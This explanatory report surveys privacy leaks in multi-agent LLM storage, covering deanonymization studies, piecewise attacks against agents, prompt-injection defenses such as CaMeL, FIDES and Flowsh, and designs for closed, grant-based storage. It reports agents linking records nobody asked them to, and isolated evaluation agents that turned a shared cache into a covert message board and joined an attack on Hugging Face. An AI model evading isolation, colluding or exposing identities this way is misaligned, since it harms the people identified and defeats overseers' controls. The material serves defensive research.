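These attacks used to require a specialist to design a method for each dataset. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the Netflix attack with agents that had only general instructions. Each agent received a few of one person's ratings, with small errors added, and had to find that person among 1,000 anonymous records. With two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded in 79 percent of cases and Claude 4.5 in 53 percent, compared with 56 to 60 percent for the older method. With eight ratings, all of them found the right record at least 97 percent of the time.

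A second experiment more closely resembles a shared folder. Ko and colleagues gave agents two tables of ten records each, one of them anonymous, with one person in both. They asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who review products spend more. Nobody asked the agents to identify anyone, but Claude 4.5 linked that person's two records in 70 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the kind of data. GPT-5 did so in 0 to 25 percent.

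An instruction to protect privacy reduced Claude's average rate from 77 to 7 percent and lowered its score on the business task only slightly, from 0.97 to 0.92. But when the user asked it to find a named person, the same instruction cut its task score from 0.99 to 0.45. The small tables made matching easier than it would be in a large company's data, so the rates do not describe ordinary use, but they suggest that an agent with access to two files may connect them without hostile intent.

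Agents can also identify people from ordinary text, which is most of what agents store. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarized each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 users, or 67 percent. When it proposed a name, it was right 90 percent of the time. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers acknowledge that people who link to their own profiles are easier to find than people who want to stay anonymous.

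Removing names is a weak defense. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews from public information about real people, and the best agents identified the person in about 48 percent of them. They then masked names and similar terms in a sample of the interviews whose subjects agents could identify. At least one agent still identified the person in 85.3 percent of the sample.

Wen and Li also told agents to protect privacy, which reduced average accuracy from 75.1 to 21.6 percent. But in 37 percent of the answers that withheld the name, the agent had found it in its search results. Some harnesses save search results in a shared folder, where another agent could read the name.

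The people in both studies had left many traces online. A typical employee may have left fewer, but a staff directory would give an agent a much shorter list of candidates than the whole internet would.

### Asking each agent for one piece

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) comes closest to testing combination leaks between agents. It describes 119 scenarios in which several agents each hold one table of harmless data. One table might match customer numbers to names, another might match the numbers to purchases, and a third might contain insurance claims. An attacker questions the agents one at a time. In the study's example, the attacker learns that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, and concludes that he is checking himself for heart trouble.

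The researchers gave the attacker a correct plan for which questions to ask, so the results approximate the most that such an attacker could obtain. They also included harmless requests that combine answers in the same way, to test whether a defense blocks useful work.

When the agents reasoned step by step but had no special defense, the attacker learned at least part of the secret in 69 percent of cases with Qwen3-32B, 66 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30 percent with GPT-5. With Qwen and Gemini, harmless requests succeeded exactly as often as sensitive ones, which suggests these agents did not distinguish between them.

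In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of sensitive cases in which the attacker learned nothing. The second is the percentage of harmless requests that succeeded.

| Defense | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| List of sensitive combinations | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
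| List and record of past questions | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Estimating what the questioner knows and wants | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| One agent votes several times | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Several agents share histories and vote | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

Telling agents which combinations were sensitive barely helped. Asking them to estimate what the questioner already knew helped a lot, but with Qwen and Gemini it blocked 12 or 13 percentage points more of the harmless requests. Group voting, where one vote was enough to refuse an answer, stopped 86 to 90 percent of the attacks without that increase in blocked harmless requests, though it requires several agents to consider each question.

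Patil and colleagues also counted how often a defense both blocked an attack and allowed the matching harmless request. Group voting, the best defense, did so in only 53 to 62 percent of pairs.

The successful defenses would be harder to use in practice for two reasons. The agents had a list of the combinations to protect, which a real firm would have to write in advance. In group voting, the agents also shared their past questions and answers. That record is a shared store, and an attacker who could read it would not need to question the agents one by one.

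### Leaks along a chain of agents

*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* asks how much can leak when agents work in sequence, each passing its output to the next. Agent *i* has private data *S*ᵢ and produces output *O*ᵢ. Suppose each output reveals at most εᵢ bits about that agent's own private data, so that *I*(*O*ᵢ; *S*ᵢ) ≤ εᵢ. The paper proves that, for *n* agents, the final output reveals at most

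*I*(*O*ₙ; *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ) ≤ Σᵢ 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ εᵢ.

A limit of 0.1 bits for each of five agents allows a total leak of 3.1 bits. The paper concludes that leaks grow exponentially along the chain and that early agents matter most.

That conclusion does not follow, because the same assumptions lead to a much lower limit. The last output's leak has two parts:

*I*(*O*ₙ; *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ) = *I*(*O*ₙ; *S*ₙ) + *I*(*O*ₙ; *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ₋₁ | *S*ₙ) ≤ εₙ + *I*(*O*ₙ₋₁; *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ₋₁).

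The first part is at most εₙ. The second can't exceed what the previous output revealed, since the last agent learns about earlier secrets only through that output. Repeating this step back to the first agent gives a total of at most ε₁ + … + εₙ, or 0.5 bits in the example.

Both limits assume that private information moves only along the chain, which isn't true when agents share a folder. Suppose the first agent has a secret bit *S*, and a file that both agents can read contains a random bit *K*. The first agent outputs *S* xor *K*, which reveals nothing about *S* alone. The second agent reads *K*, recovers *S* and includes it in the final answer. The whole secret has leaked, even though each agent kept to a local limit of zero.

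The paper's experiments do not establish exponential growth either. With LLaMA-7B on medical questions, measured leakage rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. But these figures average what each agent's output revealed about its own private data, and the total leakage in the final output could have followed a different pattern. Training the models to reveal less lowered the averages to 0.06 and 0.14, and reduced success on harmless tasks by six percentage points. Developers can use this method only if they can retrain their models and specify the private data beforehand.

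### When one agent may read every piece

Closing storage does not prevent a leak from combined pieces if one agent legitimately needs them all. Qiao, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025), using 1,000 invented tasks and six models. Each task required results from two to five tools. Each of those results also contained a small clue, and together the clues supported a sensitive conclusion that the task didn't need.

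The agents completed 98.0 percent of the tasks and revealed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6 percent. Leakage rose from 78.7 percent when a task required two results to 93.4 percent when it required five. Removing unnecessary tools hardly changed the rate, because all the clues were in results the agents needed. Privacy instructions reduced leakage by at most about three percentage points when the models' reasoning mode was off, and by about 12 when it was on. Special training reduced leakage from 78.4 to 64.8 percent on a separate set of tasks.

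This seriously limits what a closed default can do, although the researchers designed the tasks to produce such leaks and do not estimate how often they happen in practice. Some of the clues might also have stayed private if the tools had returned only the fields the task required.

A closed default still reduces the number of agents that have all the pieces. In the xor example, withholding either bit protects the secret completely, and nobody has to know which bit is dangerous. Under ticket 4471, the travel agent needs the calendar note, so it has all 13 bits even with closed storage and could probably work out who the employee is. But it can't read the medical status, so it has nothing sensitive to connect to the name. The benefits agent has the medical status but none of the three identifying facts.

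This protection weakens as an agent receives more files over time. Each approval may be correct on its own, but the last one can still complete a dangerous combination. Wu, Delattre and Cao (2026), in *Judging Before Propagation*, therefore check each item against what the recipient already has and where the planned work will send it next. They tested this on 144 cases with four agents each, some of them compromised. Without protection, runs averaged 15.84 unauthorized disclosures. Checking only the immediate recipient's history reduced this to 10.47, and checking every later recipient as well reduced it to 0.62. Accuracy on the agents' tasks fell from 81 to 78 percent.

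In that setup, accuracy fell from 81 to 62 percent when Claude Haiku 4.5 decided what to release instead of GPT-5.6 Luna. The stricter check also used about 145,000 tokens per run and assumed that the plan would not change during a task, but many agents decide what to do next as they go.

Outsiders may be able to combine pieces without access to the store. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) studied research agents that read private company documents and search the web. Someone who saw only the agents' search queries could often infer private facts by combining several of them, and training the agents solely to do their tasks better made the leakage worse. The travel agent could leak information the same way, through a series of ordinary requests to the booking site.

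## What do agents lose when storage is closed?

Closing storage leaves an agent with less information to combine, but the agent may need some of the information it can no longer read. Professional agent developers often want their agents to share more information.

### Decisions that nobody reports

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued for full sharing in June 2025. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines asking agents to copy Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One agent builds the background and another builds the bird. The first misunderstands and produces scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros., while the second makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. A third agent then has to combine the mismatched parts.

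Yan argues that giving both agents the original request would not be enough, because earlier conversation and tool results can change what the request means. Even agents with this background could choose different visual styles if neither could see the other's work. Yan therefore advises developers to "share full agent traces, not just individual messages", where a trace is the record of everything an agent has read and done.

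A serious objection to default-closed storage is that some decisions may go unreported. An agent that picks a visual style may not think of it as a decision worth reporting, so other agents don't know to ask about it. In an open folder, they could at least come across it.

Summaries are an imperfect substitute for traces. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes a large share of failures in multi-agent systems to information lost or misread between agents. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) also found unsupported claims in summaries that agents wrote for their successors. At least 1.2 percent of summaries from one open-weight model and 2.4 percent from another stated a restriction that the record did not support. At least 0.1 and 1.3 percent, respectively, stated an unsupported permission. When Chu replaced the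 false permissions with neutral text, unauthorized actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. Chu had not planned this comparison in advance, and the drop was smaller in a later set, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs.

However, passing on the full trace is expensive. In tests with GPT models, *The Handoff Tax* (2026) found that when a weaker model handed off to a stronger one, each step after the handoff cost 1.6 times as much with the raw trace as with a summary. When the stronger model handed off to the weaker one, the next agent took 2.0 times as many steps with no trace as with a summary.

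Cognition has since found an exception to its own advice. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, still recommends sharing as much context as possible, but reports that coding and review agents work best together when they share none beforehand. Cognition's review agent looks at the changed code without knowing how Devin arrived at it. It finds an average of two bugs per set of changes, about 58 percent of them severe. Yan thinks the reviewer benefits from questioning what the coding agent took for granted, and from a shorter context, since models reason worse as their context grows. Yan gives no figures for reviewers that did share context, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

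In another of Cognition's arrangements, a model that gets stuck can consult a stronger one, and Cognition recommends sending the stronger model a complete copy of the first one's context. A closed store allows this because the copy goes to one chosen reader. To avoid conflicting decisions, Cognition lets only one agent make changes while the others advise it. In the Flappy Bird example, one agent would build both the bird and the background.

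Cognition's experience suggests that closed storage also creates work for developers, who have to get agents to share what they know. An agent that manages other agents tends to assume that they have the same information as the manager. An agent that discovers something useful to the others usually doesn't report it, because its training never required this. Yan says that each problem took dedicated work to fix.

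### Sharing results without the working notes

Anthropic has a narrower reason for letting agents share files. If a subagent stores its report and sends the lead agent only a reference, the lead agent can use the original instead of a retelling and doesn't have to copy a long report into its own context.

This is a good argument for sharing a finished report, but not the failed searches and raw tool results behind it. It also fits closed storage well, since an agent can share a single file by passing a capability, which is a reference that carries permission to open that file.

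Some designs separate results from working notes. In *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026), colleagues can load a shared workspace that contains settings, generated code and version history, but never conversations, reasoning or tool logs. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, suggests letting a project manager's agent read a developer agent's summaries but not the code changes they describe.

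Sharing less can even improve agents' work. *Learning to Share* (2026) gave parallel teams of agents a common memory for their intermediate steps. Every version of this memory made the teams faster than having none, but their answers were more accurate when a language model chose which steps to store (44.4 percent of them) than when the teams stored everything. The model selected steps for usefulness, not privacy, so it could still have stored a medical detail that helped another team.

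### How much sharing helps in tests

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* measured the largest effect. GPT-6 Astra's agents almost always succeeded jointly with shared storage and never with private storage. In each trial, two of the four agents could each calculate half of an answer and needed one number from the other, while the remaining two had everything they needed. Permission to read that one number would have given the pair what they lacked, so the experiment measures what agents lose when a store is closed and access is never granted.

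*Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) studies agents on a task they could do alone but might do better together. Five copies of the same model each tried to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions, and each could test only eight inputs per function. All five had the same functions, so by pooling their results they could have up to 40 observations of each function instead of eight.

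The researchers compared agents that had a message board with agents that did not. They scored each prediction program as

*s* = 1 / (1 + MSE),

where MSE is the mean squared error. A program that always guessed the average would score 0.5, and a perfect one would score 1. With the board, the average score of Google's Argon 4 rose from 0.629 to 0.943, roughly equivalent to reducing the error from 0.59 to 0.06. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 0.113 and GPT-6 Astra gained 0.104. The other ten models gained little or nothing, and three Claude models posted no messages at all.

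The agents' working files stayed private in both conditions. Argon 4's large gain came from information the agents chose to post, so the result supports giving agents a shared board but not opening their folders to one another.

Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*, tested a board for finding data in large collections of files. Each helper agent looks after one group of files. The main agent posts a description of the data it needs, and any helper that thinks it can contribute replies. The researchers compared this with a search tool that retrieved five files and with a coordinator that chose which helper to ask. The table gives the average success rate across three sets of problems:

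| Model | Search tool | Coordinator | Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 3.87% | 5.03% | 7.90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.52% | 14.49% | 16.54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.51% | 24.01% | 28.53% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 23.00% | 27.63% | 31.43% |

Salemi and colleagues report a relative improvement of 13 to 57 percent over the best alternative. The absolute improvement was 2.0 to 4.5 percentage points. In a sample of 50 questions, the board took about as long as the coordinator but cost 1.8 times as much.

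The board was also only partly open. Every helper could read the requests, but only the main agent could read the replies, because the researchers did not want the helpers to influence one another. This design partly answers Yan's objection, since an agent can ask for useful information without knowing who has it, and the others don't have to open their files. The agent still has to realize that it needs something, though, and its request may reveal private information. If the travel agent asked everyone whether the employee under ticket 4471 needed a wheelchair, the question alone would suggest a medical problem.

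Shared memory can also save repeated work. *Collaborative Memory* (2025) simulated five users who asked questions about news articles. When half of the questions overlapped, sharing memory cut calls to the agents' knowledge bases by up to 61 percent compared with separate memories. Accuracy was similar or slightly better with sharing, so the main loss from separate memories was efficiency. In a second test, users with four different jobs could see only some of one another's memories, and the system still made fewer calls than with no sharing. The researchers could not measure accuracy in that test because the questions had no agreed answers.

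Results elsewhere are mixed. Gao and Zhang (2024) report in *INMS* that a shared pool of memories improved agents' performance on three datasets. But Eichhorn and colleagues cite CooperBench, a benchmark of coding agents in which communication brought no reliable improvement.

Studies that also measure separation find that open storage weakens it. In *CoMemBench* (2026), an undivided, searchable store scored 90.8 on making information available for coding tasks, but 73.9 on keeping it from agents that should not have it. *GateMem*, which tests shared assistants at 2,218 points in long conversations, found a consistent tension between being useful, controlling access and forgetting what users ask to delete.

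### Debugging and oversight

People read agents' files too. Suppose several agents prepare a report, and each saves its evidence under the same file name and in the same folder on every run. A developer who finds a wrong figure in the report can check whether it was already wrong in the evidence. If it was, the agent that gathered the evidence made the mistake; otherwise, a later agent did. A fixed location also lets the developer write one script that checks the files after each run.

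Without such files, the developer might have to run the job again, and the mistake might not recur. Anthropic notes that its agents behave differently from one run to the next even with identical prompts. When users complained that the agents missed obvious information, Anthropic could not tell whether the cause was a bad search, a poor choice of source or a broken tool. It found the causes after it began recording full traces.

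Cognition (2026) proposes that traces also serve reviewers and managers, saying that "Agent Traces make development legible". Its prototypes show which parts of a program an AI wrote and how a set of changes developed, but they use invented data, so they illustrate the idea without testing it.

A common record can also reveal a problem that is hard to see in any single agent's files. In July 2026, agents that were meant to be isolated from one another in OpenAI evaluations found a shared cache of software packages. They used it as a message board by creating folders whose names other agents could read. According to Eichhorn and colleagues, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Independent investigators later counted the agents on the board.

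The cache left a trail for people to investigate, but it also let the agents organize. Overseers can keep the trail and prevent agents from using the store to organize by closing it to other agents and leaving it open to an auditor. In the folder for ticket 4471, for example, an auditor could read all three files and a log of who opened them, while the travel agent could read only its own file and the calendar note. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* similarly advises developers to separate shared storage, divide it into namespaces and log its use.

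An auditor with access to everything creates a different risk, because the auditor's account can reach every piece of a possible combination leak. Anyone who took over the account could connect the employee's identity to the medical status. Not all oversight requires that much access. Anthropic says it monitors how its agents make decisions and interact without monitoring the contents of individual conversations. This kind of monitoring might reveal that the travel agent keeps trying to open medical files, but probably not that it misread a date. To investigate a particular mistake, someone would still have to read the files.

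### The cost of removing data

*AgentLeak* reports two very different effects of restricting what agents share. In one, task success dropped to between 35 and 65 percent across 50 scenarios where agents could not share any sensitive data. The paper does not give the success rate for the same scenarios without restrictions, so the size of the drop is unknown. In another of its tests, unrestricted agents succeeded 78.6 percent of the time. If that rate also applied here, the drop would be about 14 to 44 percentage points.

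The other experiment used 120 scenarios in CrewAI and LangChain. A filter masked private fields in messages and memory unless they were on a list of fields the task needed. Leaks through messages and memory fell from 31.5 to 2.4 percent, and task success fell from 78.6 to 73.9 percent. That 4.7-point loss could plausibly be as small as 1.2 points or as large as 8.2. It occurred mostly where agents had a legitimate reason to share data, so the list may sometimes have been too short, or the filter may have masked too much. *AgentLeak* suggests that a healthcare company would probably accept such a loss but that the maker of a consumer product might not.

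Both experiments changed what agents could send, whereas closing a store changes who can read it. If a filter removes "Tuesday mornings" from the calendar note, the travel agent can't use the note even with permission to read it. A closed store keeps the whole note and shows it to any agent with permission. The RECONS results also suggest that much of the loss from redaction is avoidable, since RECONS kept most authorized data.

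Closed storage could still do worse than the filter. If nobody gives the travel agent permission, it can't read any of the note, whereas the filter would remove only one field. The refusal is at least easy to notice. An agent that receives a note with a detail missing may carry on and book the wrong flight.

### Too many requests for access

Closed storage only works well if someone grants the access that agents need. A person could approve every request, but people who see many similar requests may start approving them without reading them, which is called approval fatigue. If ten agents each make 20 requests a day, a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each would need 100 minutes a day. If only one request in 200 is improper, a reviewer who approves everything will be right 99.5 percent of the time but will miss every improper request.

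Frequent refusals can also lead developers to grant too much access. Datadog suspected that some cloud customers had done this, but it did not measure how often. Android's "All files access" permission likewise spread to apps that weren't file managers. A store with such grants may be nearly as open as before, even though its owner believes it is closed.

These are good reasons not to ask a person about every file, but weaker reasons to leave everything open, because many requests follow a pattern. The firm could decide once that a travel agent may read the calendar note for the ticket it is working on, and have reviewers check only unusual requests, such as one for the medical status. This works less well for open-ended research, where agents' needs are hard to predict and unusual requests are common.

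### Which tasks need open sharing

Open sharing can help agents most when they work on the same problem and each knows something the others don't. Eichhorn and colleagues found that agents posted more messages when their tasks overlapped more, and posted the fewest when they could make the most observations on their own.

Even close cooperation may depend more on short messages than on open files. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) found that communication was critical for coordination, while the value of keeping notes depended on the model. About 41 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's messages assigned an action to a teammate, 39 percent proposed a joint goal, and 36 percent concerned timing. Teammates can act on a message such as "you fetch the wood" without access to the sender's working files.

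The studies do not compare open and closed folders across different kinds of work, but together they suggest the following choices:

| Task | What agents need from one another | Plausible arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring one research question | Leads, partial results and failed attempts | A folder open to the agents on that job |
| Building parts of one product | Design decisions | An open project folder, or only one agent making changes |
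| Answering similar questions for several users | Earlier answers that contain nothing private | Shared answers and closed working files |
| Checking finished work | The finished work | Closed storage, with access to that work |
| Handling one person's travel and benefits | A few known details | Closed storage, with access to those details |
| Handling unrelated customers' cases | Usually nothing | Closed storage |

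Exploratory research is the best case for an open folder, because nobody can predict which failed experiment or half-finished idea will help another agent. Yet even this work does not always require one. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent with subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2 percent on the company's own research test, although the subagents could not coordinate with one another. Much of that gain probably came from using more tokens. Some early subagents repeated one another's searches, and Anthropic responded by giving each subagent a clearer assignment.

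## How would default-closed storage for agents work?

Developers can close agents' storage without cutting the agents off from one another. According to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, current frameworks either share all memory or give each agent a store that no other agent can read. But CrewAI's branches and read-only views already fall in between. The survey suggests access-control lists adapted to records in ordinary language, which it calls "a natural but unexplored solution".

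A closed store that still lets agents cooperate could work as follows:

1. Each running copy of an agent has its own storage area. Everything it writes goes there, along with the tool results and conversation logs that the harness saves for it.
2. Each copy receives a secret key when it starts. The storage system uses the key to identify the agent behind every request and ignores any name the agent gives for itself.
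3. When an agent writes a file, the system records who wrote it, when, for which task and from which sources.
4. An agent that needs another agent's file asks for it. A rule set by the firm, or a person, then issues a grant, which names one file, one reader, what the reader may do and when the permission ends.
5. The system makes the same check however a request arrives, whether by file name, by identifier, through a search or through a folder listing.
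6. The grant expires when the task ends or the time runs out.
7. The system logs every grant, read and refusal. Auditors can read the log, but agents can't.

The whole rule for reading fits on one line. Agent *a* may read file *f* at time *t* only if

owner(*f*) = *a*, or a grant of *f* to *a* is in force at *t*.

This rule applies regardless of how sensitive the file is, though whoever decides on a request can use the facts from the third step. The log should contain file identifiers but not contents, since *AgentLeak* found private data in agents' logs more often than in their shared memory.

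Permission to read data should not include permission to change it. In AIM, Microsoft's shared memory (Johnson et al.), only the user who created a memory can update or delete it, even if everyone can read it. For exploratory research, one permission could give every agent on the job access to a whole folder.

### What the travel agent would see

Suppose the firm from the earlier example adopts this design. It sets one standing rule, which lets a travel agent read the calendar note for the ticket it is working on. The copy of the travel agent that handles ticket 4471 might then do the following:

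| Travel agent's action | Storage system's response | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for files about ticket 4471 | Searches only the files this copy may read | Its own travel record |
| Asks for the employee's scheduling limits | Applies the standing rule and grants the calendar note until the trip is booked | "No meetings Tuesday mornings" |
| Guesses the name of the medical file | Finds no grant | "Not found", the same reply as for a file that doesn't exist |
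| Asks for the medical file because the employee may need a wheelchair | Finds no rule and sends the request to a person, who asks the employee | "Wheelchair needed", if the employee agrees |
| Opens the calendar note again after booking | Finds that the grant has expired | "Not found" |

The travel agent never sees the medical status, the insurer's full reply or the names of those files. Copies of the travel agent that are booking other people's trips don't see the calendar note.

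The design has limits even in this simple case. A grant releases a whole file, so if the calendar agent had written "no meetings Tuesday mornings because of dialysis", the travel agent would have read the reason too. The firm could reduce this risk by having the calendar agent save unavailable times in a separate record with no room for comments. The travel agent can probably still identify the employee from the two records it is allowed to read.

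### Permissions that depend on sources

*Collaborative Memory*, a design from the consulting company Accenture, controls access with rules instead of individual grants. It keeps two sets of permissions, both of which can change at any time. One specifies which agents each user may call, and the other specifies which resources, such as databases and tools, each agent may use. Every stored record permanently lists the agents that contributed to it and the resources they used.

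When agent *a* works for user *u* at time *t*, it may receive record *m* only if

agents(*m*) ⊆ agents(*u*, *t*) and resources(*m*) ⊆ resources(*a*, *t*).

The user must have permission to call every agent that contributed to the record, and the agent must have permission to use every resource the record draws on. This is related to attribute-based access control, in which a system grants or denies each request based on facts about the requester, the object and the circumstances. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology described that approach in a 2014 guide.

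The rule works well for summaries. If an agent summarized the files under ticket 4471, the insurer's database would be among the summary's resources, so the travel agent couldn't read the summary. The system applies current permissions to old records, so if the firm withdraws an agent's access to a database, the agent also loses access to everything that others derived from it.

But the rule can also block too much. If the calendar agent wrote its note after reading the employee's calendar, the travel agent could read the note only if it had permission to use the calendar. To share one line, the firm would have to give the travel agent access to the whole calendar. The firm can avoid this by granting access to only the file that contains the note.

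*Collaborative Memory* also separates each user's private records from shared ones. In the experiments, a language model prepared records for storage, with instructions to redact, anonymize or paraphrase them. This step still relies on the model's judgment at write time, but the permission rule limits who can read any detail it misses.

The researchers tested changing permissions with five users and five scientific collections. They repeated 100 questions as they added permissions and then removed them. Accuracy rose and fell with access, and users reached only the agents and collections that their current permissions allowed. The test did not include an attacker, and the researchers acknowledge that language models may still cause occasional "policy breaches".

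### A check that one route skipped

MemClaw, the memory service that Margalit and colleagues tested, is closer to the design above. It is meant to check every record it returns against the reader's scope. It also identifies the agent from its key and discards any identity the agent supplies.

Each agent has a trust level from 0 to 3. At level 1, an agent may write for its own team. It needs level 2 to read other teams' records and level 3 to write to them.

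On May 30, 2026, the researchers had a level 1 agent request another team's record by its identifier. The service should have refused, but it returned the record. It identified the agent correctly, but its code for such requests checked only whether the record belonged to the same customer. The identifier therefore acted as an unintended capability, since any of the customer's agents that learned it could read the record.

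MemClaw's operators fixed the gap the next day. In a larger test, all 36 requests by level 1 agents for other teams' records failed, while all 36 by level 2 agents succeeded. The service now returns "not found" for a forbidden request, so it doesn't confirm that the record exists. Android's folder picker had a similar fault because it used its own copy of the access rules. A single piece of code that checks every request would make such gaps less likely.

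Search was less reliable. The researchers searched for each record on behalf of agents that should not see it, using a filter meant to return only records from the searching agent's team. The search still returned the forbidden record in 72 of 164 cases. It also missed 4 of 28 records it should have found. The searches used a key with access to all the customer's data, so they don't show that an agent's own key would have returned forbidden records. In another test, none of 80 searches from outside a team found that team's records. Margalit and colleagues report no later test of the search filter.

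The researchers include the service's makers, and they recommend that others repeat the tests. They did publish several unflattering results. All their tests used one customer's account, so they did not test whether MemClaw keeps different customers' data separate.

MemClaw also makes some legitimate sharing difficult. An agent needs level 3, the highest trust level, to reassign a record to another agent, even within its own team. If a firm's agents did this often, the firm might give many of them level 3, which would undermine least privilege. Margalit and colleagues recommend a lower requirement for sharing within a team.

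The researchers created 50 chains of four records, each record derived from the one before, and traced every chain back to its origin with the correct writer at each step. This is encouraging for auditors.

### Permissions that travel with the data

A grant controls who can open a file but not what the reader does with it afterward. CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, address this limitation by attaching information to the data.

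CaMeL attaches permissions and a record of origin to individual values, such as an address or the text of a document, and checks both whenever the agent calls a tool. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model that plans the work never sees untrusted tool results. The system stores the results in variables, which the planning model refers to only by name. A second model, which can't call any tools, can read the contents and answer questions about them.

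Suppose an email contains a hostile instruction to forward the medical file. CaMeL's planning model can have the second model summarize the email, but the planning model never reads the instruction and so can't obey it. But its plan also can't depend on what the email contains, which makes a request such as "do whatever is on my to-do list" difficult.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which relaxes this restriction. FIDES gives every piece of data two labels, one for who may read it and one for whether it comes from a trusted source. The planning model may look inside a variable, but its whole conversation then takes on the variable's labels, which limits what it may do afterward. It can often avoid this by sending the second model a narrow question, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A yes-or-no answer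 reveals only one bit, which leaves an attacker almost no room for an instruction.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks. After they corrected cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks turned off. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent. The checks therefore provide the security, while variables help agents complete more work when the checks are on.

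These are the shares of tasks completed with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking:

| Kind of task | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered much of the performance lost to the checks in three areas but did worse than the basic agent in travel, partly because GPT-4o often used the variables incorrectly. With OpenAI's o1, which is better at reasoning, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks. Kolluri and colleagues put the performance loss for CaMeL and FIDES on AgentDojo at up to 30 percent.

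FIDES does not prevent the implicit flows that Denning described. An outsider who can see which tools an agent calls may infer something about private data from the sequence, even if the calls contain none of that data. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter rule impractical because it would stop an agent from doing anything publicly visible after reading private data.

### Hostile instructions and careless agents

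CaMeL and FIDES were designed to defend against hostile instructions, not careless sharing. They assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, and that the danger comes from text an attacker has written. But the agents in *AgentLeak* leaked information about as often without an attack as with one.

In Kolluri and colleagues' tests, an agent was allowed to send data out if either every recipient had permission to read it or nothing untrusted had influenced the decision. The second condition assumes that an agent acting only on trusted information meant to release the data. So if the benefits agent had read only trusted company files, it could carelessly send the medical status to the booking site without breaking the rules.

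Costa and colleagues also define a stricter rule, which lets data out only when every recipient is allowed to read it. To prevent careless sharing, a firm would have to apply this rule to messages between its own agents as well as to outside tools. Someone would also have to label the data correctly, since neither system can protect a medical file labeled public.

### Labels stored with files

Two later systems build on FIDES. One is Prudentia, described by Kolluri and colleagues, which gives the planning model the rules so that it can try to find a plan that satisfies them. Prudentia can also prompt a person to approve a piece of untrusted data once, rather than approve each action based on it, so an email with ten tasks needs one approval instead of ten. On AgentDojo with o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals across successfully completed tasks, compared with 37 for FIDES. It completed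 73.2 percent of the tasks, compared with 75.7 percent for FIDES.

The other paper, *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), is more relevant to shared folders. It extends labels to the command line, where agents run programs and work directly with files. It is hard to predict what a command will read, so Flowsh runs each one in an isolated environment and records which files it opens and which websites it contacts. Anything the command writes receives the combined labels of everything it read.

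Flowsh stores these labels with the files, so they remain after the conversation ends. A second agent that opens a file a month later is under the same restrictions, provided it also works through Flowsh. File names, which can themselves reveal information, have a separate label. In the example settings, the default is closed: only the user can read a file with no label.

Flowsh holds back a command's changes to files until it has checked them. If a change breaks a rule, a person can see what the command did and accept or discard all its changes together. Flowsh can't take back data sent over the internet, so it blocks forbidden requests before they are sent. The agent may then ask for permission to reach one destination for the length of one command.

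Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a setup that did not restrict agents but asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee that an action was safe. They used 17 office tasks and Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with the model GPT-6.2 Sol:

| Setup | Office tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
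| No restrictions, with approvals | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Flowsh, with approvals | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |
| Flowsh, nobody available to approve | 58.8% | 0 | 61.8% | 0 |

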